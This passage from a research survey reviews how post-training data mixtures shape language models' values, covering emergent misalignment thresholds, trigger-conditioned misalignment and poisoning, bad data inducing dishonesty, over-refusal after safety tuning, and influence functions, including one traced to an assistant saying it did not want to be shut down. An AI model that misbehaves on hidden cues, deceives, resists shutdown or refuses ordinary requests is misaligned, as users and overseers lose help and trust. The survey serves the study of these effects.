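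On average, the students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers for every training sequence, group comparison, student and task. The students' agreement scores were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, while the teachers' were 62.8 points apart on covered questions. Each test set had only 52 to 100 questions, so one answer could move a score by one or two points. The consistent direction is therefore better evidence of transfer than the size of any one gap.

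A tendency to choose certain option numbers may account for part of the transfer. On the common-sense test, which also used numbered options, paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1. But the transfer also appeared with lettered options and with mathematics solutions written out in full, so option numbers alone can't explain it.

### Which stage sets the values?

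In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through SFT and then preference training on ordinary datasets. At regular intervals, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 open-ended questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers define a stance's drift as the change in its average probability between two points in training.

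SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat's neutral answers probably reflect the tendencies of GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its responses.

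Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training: DPO, PPO (reinforcement learning with a reward model) and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. They report little or no drift with two popular preference datasets. That description fits climate change, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, less well than abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 in the run they show in detail.

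They attribute the generally small effect to a low "value gap" in the popular datasets, meaning that the preferred and rejected responses often differ in style or tone but take the same stance. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, and trained models to prefer one side or the other. For Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, the results on immigration depended heavily on the algorithm. When the data favoured support, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make it the model's main stance.

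In both studies, SFT readily moved models towards the opinions in its data, and the effect of later training depended on the preferences a model already had. Preference training had strong effects in Liu and colleagues' work but weak ones with Bhatia and colleagues' ordinary datasets. Most of this difference probably comes from the data. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' experiment set one group's answer against the other's, which made the value gap as large as possible. Bhatia and colleagues also found a large effect when they used similarly opposed pairs. The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs included a KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, while Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs had none.

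Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, propose an internal reason for SFT's larger effect. They identified patterns of activity inside models linked to repeating text and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. SFT changed these patterns substantially, while reward-based training mostly kept them but changed how often the model entered them or how strongly they affected its output. The researchers did not test opinions, but if opinions work in the same way, it would be harder for reward-based training to create a stance that SFT had not already made available.

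### How much depends on the starting model?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of starting model can matter more than the feedback data or the training method. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone asks for an opinion on a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses among eight replies, such as calling it "terrible" or "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing to care about one or the other.

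Researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model in eight combinations, using one of two feedback datasets and either DPO or PPO. As expected, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, made the models more informative than HH-RLHF, which stresses harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did throughout, and training both on the same feedback did not close the gap. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

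Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain the lasting difference, but both models had already gone through their developers' own post-training, which could equally explain it. The runs were also short, with one pass of SFT and one of preference training.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence about pretraining. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, and found that reward models built on different pretrained models systematically favour different values. The differences remained when they trained reward models from different pretrained models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. A developer could therefore weight every annotator in the same way and still get different scores by changing the pretrained model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025)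 reports a similar result for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. These biases came mainly from pretraining, and randomness in fine-tuning added a little variation.

Liu and colleagues found that, with SFT, starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of a pretrained one changed the agreement score by only 0.02 on average. The starting model mattered more with DPO and GRPO. So it seems to matter least when SFT data answer the test questions directly, and more when the data relate to a value only indirectly or when preference training builds on the answers a model already tends to give.

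### Training one value shifts others

Developers can't always change one value without affecting others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express 15 traits, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They used a language model to label the values in four public preference datasets. For each trait, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and made that response the preferred one. After training the models on these pairs with DPO, they counted how often the trait appeared in answers to 6,360 prompts about political issues.

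Training alone had little effect on models that had already gone through post-training. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, a trait appeared on average in 2.8% of answers before training and 4.5% after. An instruction to express the trait, without training, raised the figure to 42.9%, and the instruction and training together raised it to 48.8%. Training had more effect on the pretrained Mistral model, where the figure rose from 1.6% to 10.5%.

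The amount of data also predicted the result poorly. With training and instructions combined, justice appeared in about 50% of answers after 3,590 training pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after 15,758. This is probably largely because justice is more relevant than curiosity to political questions. Lowering the temperature β from 0.9 to 0.01 raised the share of answers in which creativity appeared from about 10% to 51%. The theory of DPO predicts that smaller values of β produce more drift, but Bhatia and colleagues report that they produce less. A small β also shrinks each early update, so the length of training might explain the disagreement.

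Models trained for one trait often expressed related ones, such as innovation after training for creativity and fairness after training for justice. Training for any of the 15 traits made models more likely to validate the user's feelings and express empathy. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse harmful requests more often, even though the examples didn't come only from safety datasets. Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did.

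These side effects don't come from the weights alone. Arora and colleagues compared the original models with models that were both trained and instructed to express the trait. An instruction to be creative might by itself make a model more willing to write something harmful. The labels were also imperfect. People who checked the examples chosen for empathy found it in only 38% of them.

### From opinions to conduct

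Refusals are a kind of behavior, and it would be hard to guess from a survey which traits reduce them. Multiple-choice tests record which option a model picks in one format. They can't show whether the model would slant a news summary, give different advice to different users, or treat people unequally when making decisions.

Liu and colleagues examined part of this gap with three tests of social bias. One test measures stereotyped answers to questions, and another measures a preference for stereotyped sentences. Scores on both stayed fairly stable as the share of each group's opinions changed. The third test asks for yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, genders and races. Its scores varied, most clearly for the party data and very one-sided mixtures, but in no consistent direction. A shift in survey answers therefore didn't reliably predict how a model would treat people.

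The open questions in *Value Drifts* are closer to ordinary use, because the model writes its own answer and can qualify it or decline to take a side. But labeling each answer only as support, neutrality or opposition hides the reasons behind it. As Bhatia and colleagues note, a model that opposes immigration for economic reasons gets the same label as one that opposes it for cultural reasons, although the two might give different advice to an employer who wants to hire from abroad.

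## How small a share of the data can change a model's character?

In the experiments on opinions, models shifted mostly on the questions they had trained on. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and later researchers produced it with wrong advice about health, law, money and car repair.

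Those experiments used only bad data. In ordinary post-training, bad examples slip in among good ones, so developers need to know how many bad examples a mixture can contain before the model's character changes.

### Thresholds for emergent misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was still mild. Part of this difference may come from the test, since about 10 of the 44 questions concerned health.

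The bad data had changed even the models that scored zero. Wang and colleagues also tracked a pattern of internal activity, the "toxic persona", that is strongest when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. This pattern grew more active with only 5% bad data, when the models still gave no misaligned answers.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained the same model on the same number of examples and found higher thresholds. Incorrect code had no visible effect on moral alignment even when it made up 90% of the data. In finance, health and law, clear effects appeared only above 75%. The paper calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant in its results section, but describes a dramatic loss of safety at 10% in its conclusion. The plotted scores match the results section. The "100% correct" baseline is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning,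 so the experiment can't separate the harm done by wrong answers from the harm done by fine-tuning itself.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that much smaller shares of bad data made models less honest. They mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data, then tested whether models under pressure would contradict their own stated beliefs, for example by assuring customers that a harmful product was healthy. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell 25% below its level before fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly reports substantial dishonesty from 1% to 5% bad data, and only marginal gains in honesty when the share is reduced from 50%.

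| Study | Model | Incorrect data | Behaviour tested | Share at which an effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Health advice | Malicious or unethical answers | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Code | Malicious or unethical answers | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Finance, health, law | Misaligned answers | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Code | Misaligned answers | None up to 90% |
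| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice | Dishonesty under pressure | 1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical advice | Reasoning and answer disagree | 2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice | Reasoning and answer disagree | 30% |

The last two thresholds rest on weak evidence. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% amounts to about seven answers. Llama's rate rose from 25.7% with no bad data to 30.6% with 30% bad data, but was only 26.7% with 50%.

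Some of the disagreement between the other rows comes from how each team measured misbehaviour. Ouyang and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable answer, so they could have missed misbehaviour that would appear in 5% of randomly sampled answers. Shading the truth under pressure is also a smaller change in a model's behaviour than declaring a wish to rule humanity, so a test for it should detect the effect of a smaller share of the training data.

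The effect also depends on the format of the data and on which examples are chosen. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that moving the same content from an advice-seeking format to a coding format, or the reverse, lowers the misalignment rate considerably. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the bad data produced up to 60% misalignment, while another produced only 20%.

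Models differ even more. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on the same thirteen datasets and measured how much eight kinds of misbehaviour increased, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest figure may not reflect resistance to the training, because the fine-tuning method did not modify a large part of that model's unusual architecture.

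A misalignment rate of a few percent is weak evidence that bad examples caused it, unless the experiment includes a matching run on good data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a model on harmless but crude data about scatological preferences, and 4.5% of its coherent answers met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. Other researchers had reported 4.0% for deliberately misaligned code.

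### Reversing the change

Good data can undo emergent misalignment quickly, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 more steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, a different subject from code, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. They advise developers to check the data used near the end of training most carefully, which suggests that an example's position in the run can act as a kind of weight.

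Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt that such recoveries are as fast as they appear. They alternated risky and sound financial advice while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. About 40 sound examples seemed to restore the model, which then stayed well behaved through a second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They didn't repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so its result may stand. Still, the number of examples needed for recovery means little if the good and bad answers also differ in style.

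### Models that misbehave only on cue

Diluting bad data can also hide the misalignment it causes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built sets of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the set. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on these mixtures gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. With 20% poisonous recipes, the GPT-4o model also matched the original on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned.

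Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a stronger version of the result. The cue here was a system prompt, placed before the conversation, with an instruction to format answers as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the cue, some misalignment appeared even at 5% insecure code, and more than quadrupling the share of insecure code barely changed the rate for GPT-4o.

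The formula for weighted frequencies helps explain this. Poisonous recipes were 20% of the data but 100% of the fish recipes, so the model saw no safe fish recipes to counter them. The safe recipes for other dishes mainly gave the model evidence that the bad behaviour was limited to fish. A model may learn such a limit without benign data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful medical examples with a trigger in the prompt and no benign examples. The model then gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Adding the largest amount of benign data tested lowered the rate with the trigger only to 18.5%.

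Further training on good data also leaves some misaligned behaviour in place. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on another 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then passed the standard test, but under the coding cue it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original GPT-4o gave none. The remaining rate is small, and dilution and later training both reduced misbehaviour overall.

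An average score is therefore a poor way to judge a mixture. Suppose one request in fifty contains the cue and 22.3% of the answers to those requests are misaligned. The average over all requests is 0.45%, which looks like noise. Averaging over questions can also hide opposite trends. On one question, which offers to grant the model a wish, conditional misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose, although the overall average went up. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. A developer comparing two mixtures would learn more from separate scores for each behaviour and from test prompts that imitate each part of the training data.

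### How few safety examples produce refusals?

A small share of safety examples can also make a model safer. In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds.

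Bianchi and colleagues also found that even a model trained without safety data rejected hateful claims when they asked whether it agreed with them. The same model would still write arguments for those claims on request.

Later experiments confirm the trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as safety examples increase, the safety gains shrink and the model refuses more harmless prompts. *DataRx* shows the same general pattern in three models. The type of example can matter more than the number. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 4.5% of plain harmless requests before it was trained only on adversarial harmful prompts, and between 32% and 36% afterward.

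Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest current evidence in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They started with a Llama 3.1 model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and compared harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. TRIDENT and WildJailbreak are publicly available safety datasets.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
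|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half look-alikes | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Look-alikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (harmful only), random subset | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak (both kinds) | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Using eight times as much TRIDENT data made almost no difference to either score, while replacing half of the harmful requests with look-alikes halved the refusals. The refusal tests use prompts designed to sound dangerous, so these rates overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. The mixture also led to more unsafe answers to harmful requests, and this increase was larger in a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. In that model, 9.7% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after training on the half-and-half set, compared with 2.8% after training on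 the full TRIDENT set, although the half-and-half set led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

Rewording the answers can also limit refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that state a refusal with ones that give only the reasons against helping. Training on reasons alone led to fewer false refusals at every size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Patterns that come from separate blocks of data

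Developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each meant to produce one behaviour, and the prompts in a block often share features unrelated to that behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to use those features as signals for how to respond. Unwanted refusals are one kind of error that can result.

Their main case is Tülu 3, whose training data are public. One block of about 11,000 prompts trains the model to challenge false premises. It includes some 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", all answered with a denial. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In a block of mathematics problems, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In the same block, 65% of the responses use a Python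 algebra library, which Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to unrelated mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of the library rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because it often made up the results. This habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Commercial models make similar mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. In an automated search for unjustified refusals, four of the six commercial models tested wrongly refused all 75 final prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused only 1%. The search kept the worst cases it found, so these figures measure how easy such refusals are to find, not how often users meet them.

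These problems depend on whether a feature of the prompt, such as LaTeX or a question about an inventor, appears almost entirely with one kind of answer. A developer who looks only at the size of each block would miss them.

### Share or number?

Most threshold experiments can't show whether the share of bad examples matters or their absolute number. Wang and colleagues always used 6,000 examples, so a dataset with 25% bad examples always contained 1,500 of them. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the number of bad examples fixed and vary the amount of other data.

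Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this for hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Tülu 3 is a less controlled example. Only 220 of its 940,000 prompts, or 0.02%, concern its own identity, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer, Ai2, had also made other companies' models. The earlier attempt to dilute political examples with general knowledge questions suggests the same thing.

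Other results suggest that the share of examples matters more than their number. Murray and colleagues varied the number of questions about inventions in the Tülu 3 data. Adding questions whose answers correctly confirmed a true invention reduced the false denials, even though every misleading example was still there. In Li and colleagues' experiments, harmless look-alikes also reduced refusals, but they replaced harmful requests, so the number of harmful requests fell too.

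These findings are consistent with each other if a model's behavior depends on the share of examples among similar prompts. If 250 questions about inventions are all answered with a denial, the formula for weighted frequencies gives a 100% probability of a denial, even after 250,000 unrelated mathematics problems are added. Adding 250 confirmations in the same format lowers that probability to 50%. Real models can do better, because they can often distinguish true claims from false ones. In the Tülu 3 experiments, models still rejected more than 90% of false claims after the confirmations were added. The absolute number of examples also matters, because a model needs enough examples, and enough updates on them, to learn a pattern at all.

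A source's effective share of the mixture can therefore make its influence look smaller than it is. In *Jais 3*, safety and identity data made up only 0.22% of training tokens but came to roughly 250,000 examples, far more than the 1,000 that were enough for Bianchi and colleagues. Whether that many examples also cause needless refusals depends largely on how many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones accompany them, which a developer can't tell from the share or the count.

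## Can influence functions find the examples behind a value?

A few hundred questions about inventions gave Tülu 3 a habit of false denials, and a developer would struggle to find them by reading 940,000 prompts. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the behaviour would change if a developer slightly changed one example's weight. Statisticians introduced it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. A perfect version would let a developer identify the examples behind a refusal habit or a political leaning. Existing versions can often rank examples usefully, but their predictions about single examples are much less reliable.

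### The derivative with respect to one weight

Suppose that training has reached the minimum θ* of the weighted loss L(θ) = Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ). The gradient of the total is then zero, because the pulls of the different examples cancel out. Now raise the weight of example m by a tiny amount ε. This adds ε∇ℓₘ to the gradient, so the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to restore the balance. For a small shift, the gradient of the original loss changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Balance therefore requires

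HΔ + ε∇ℓₘ = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓₘ

Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of an answer. It changes by ∇φᵀΔ, and dividing by ε gives the influence function:

dφ/dwₘ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

The last factor, ∇ℓₘ, is the direction in which the loss on example m rises fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. This gradient is small if the model already predicts the example well. The Hessian measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the parameters in each direction, so its inverse allows the most movement in directions that the data barely constrain. The first factor, ∇φ, converts the parameters' movement into a change in the behaviour. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that if φ is the loss on a test question, a positive influence means the example makes the model worse at that question.

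The earlier dataset of 900 examples that answer A and 100 that answer B allows an exact check. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, the log-odds of answering B. The probability of B is then p = σ(θ), and the training loss is lowest at p = 0.1. The factors are as follows.

- The behaviour is p itself, and its gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.09.
- Each example adds p(1 − p) to the Hessian, for a total of 1,000 × 0.09 = 90.
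- The gradient of a B example's loss is −(1 − p) = −0.9, and that of an A example's loss is p = 0.1.

The influence of one B example is therefore −0.09 × (1/90) × (−0.9) = 0.0009, and the influence of one A example is −0.0001. The B example's influence is nine times as large in magnitude because the model gives it a lower probability. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the Hessian would be 900 and each influence would be a tenth as large.

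Removing an example changes its weight by −1, so the formula predicts that removing one B example will lower p from 10% to 9.91%. The weighted frequencies give the same figure. If 50 B examples are removed, the formula predicts 5.5% and the true value is 5.3%. If all 100 are removed, it predicts 1% and the true value is zero. The influence function approximates a curve by a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as the change in weights grows.

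Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the derivation. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, so the Hessian H may have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number called damping. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 0.1, their inverses are 0.01 and 10. With λ = 1, these become about 0.01 and 0.9, so damping stops a direction that the data hardly constrain from dominating the score.

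The result then estimates how the finished model would change if a developer trained it a little more or less on one example while penalising changes to its parameters and to its outputs on the other data. This local change is slightly different from retraining without the example. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against the effect of the local change, but left open how well that effect matches what happens in full training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

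### What makes the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries and is far too large to store or invert. An older method approximates the inverse through repeated steps, often thousands, that each take at least as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a faster method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

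1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
2. Assume that the inputs to a layer are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's matrix then splits into two much smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients.
3. Find the main directions, or eigenvectors, of this approximation and measure how much the gradients actually vary along each one. Use these measurements in place of the values that the assumption implied.
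4. Add λ to each measured value and invert it.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 17 million each. A developer also saves work by multiplying the behaviour's gradient by the inverse once, then comparing the result with each training example's gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to calculate influences for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case that comes close to a question about values, they searched part of the pretraining data for the passages that most favoured an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel about a spaceship's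 computer that seems lonely and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seems to draw on a theme, and the statement looks more like imitation of such stories than the product of planning. But the assistant had been fine-tuned, and the calculations used pretrained models, so they can't show what post-training contributed.

Some researchers save more time by dropping the Hessian and comparing gradients alone. This ignores curvature, which measures how sharply the training loss bends in each direction. For example, a behaviour might depend equally on two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1. One training example has a gradient of 1.5 along the first direction. Another has a gradient of 1 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Both gradients have a dot product of 1.5 with the behaviour's gradient, but the examples' influences are 0.015 and 0.51, a 34-fold difference.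 Cosine similarity, a common variant, also ignores the size of the gradients. In the one-parameter example, it would score every B example 1 and every A example −1, hiding the ninefold difference between them.

### Differentiating through the training run

Exact methods don't assume that training has reached a minimum. Training is a sequence of updates, and an example's weight enters every update that uses it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies the chain rule backwards from the finished model to the first step and adds up the effects of each example's weight along the way. It fixes the random seed and the data order, so the result describes one particular model.

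To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual loss on a test question with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for chance. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on instruction data, the exact method's correlation was 0.97, while EK-FAC and another popular method did no better than chance. The exact method became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason that the straight line failed in the example above.

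The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it must be repeated for each behaviour. Explaining thousands of answers separately would therefore take thousands of calculations, but a value measured as an average over those answers is a single number and needs only one.

Long training runs cause another problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small models that learned arithmetic from scratch alongside ordinary web text. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Capping the growing numbers made every score finite, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

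Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues kept the data but changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns among kinds of data were much more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. After all the worked examples were removed for part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The worked examples shared the test's format, which partly explains why they mattered so much.

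These were arithmetic models with at most 152 million parameters, and fine-tuning a finished model may be more stable. But if the same holds for values, a developer could learn that a dataset encourages flattery but not which of its examples would do so in the next run.

Random variation between runs can also hide an effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest predicting the whole range of models that a dataset could produce. In a small regression task, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A safety example could likewise leave the average refusal rate unchanged while preventing an occasional run from going badly wrong. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the result of differentiating through training approaches ordinary influence functions as training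 gets longer, even when the loss has no unique minimum. This may help explain why influence functions sometimes work in networks that violate the classical assumptions.

### Turning a value into a number

All these methods need a measure of behaviour, φ, that has a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. For example, to study candour and tact, φ can be the log-probability of the candid answer minus that of the tactful one. Open answers are harder because a judge scores the finished text, and that score has no such gradient.

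*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* solves this with a method borrowed from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes ten answers to each of 44 questions, and a judge model scores each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 9. The researchers subtract the question's average score from each answer's score and weight the gradient of that answer's log-probability by the result. If a question had only three answers, scoring 2, 8 and 8, their weights would be −4, 2 and 2. Subtracting the average removes whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. If all ten answers to a question score the same, the question contributes nothing, as in GRPO.

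In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measure the behaviour inside the model. They define φ as the strength of the model's internal activity along a direction that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. They argue that matching the words of a test answer can lead to the wrong data. For one answer that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Influence functions using the new φ picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

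Which training examples count as responsible depends on the target, which reflects either the judge's idea of alignment or the examples that researchers used to find the "evil" direction.

### Which bad examples cause misalignment?

Retraining is the real test of an influence ranking. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to the 44 questions misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the fine-tuning, using twelve combinations of random seed and data order for each condition.

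| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking clearly contains information, because the two selections differ by about 15 percentage points. But removing the worst fifth of the examples left nearly nine-tenths of the misalignment. The least influential examples apparently diluted worse ones, but training on them alone still produced a misaligned model.

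Small subsets show the differences between examples more clearly. Different selections of 5% of the data gave very different misalignment rates, and even a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% by influence, about 59 examples, reproduced most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% caused almost none. When they split the data into ten equal groups by influence, the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 points above a random group's, and the least influential group's rate was about 20 points below it.

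The most influential examples tend to give clearly wrong advice with confidence. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post at random on social media and hope for the best. The least influential examples include one that is unhelpful rather than wrong, suggesting that an experienced business analyst take a beginner's class in Excel. The researchers also had a model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities, but these ratings predicted the effects of training less well than the influence scores did. Some of the difference may come from how well the model learned the narrow task. It gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth of the examples, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

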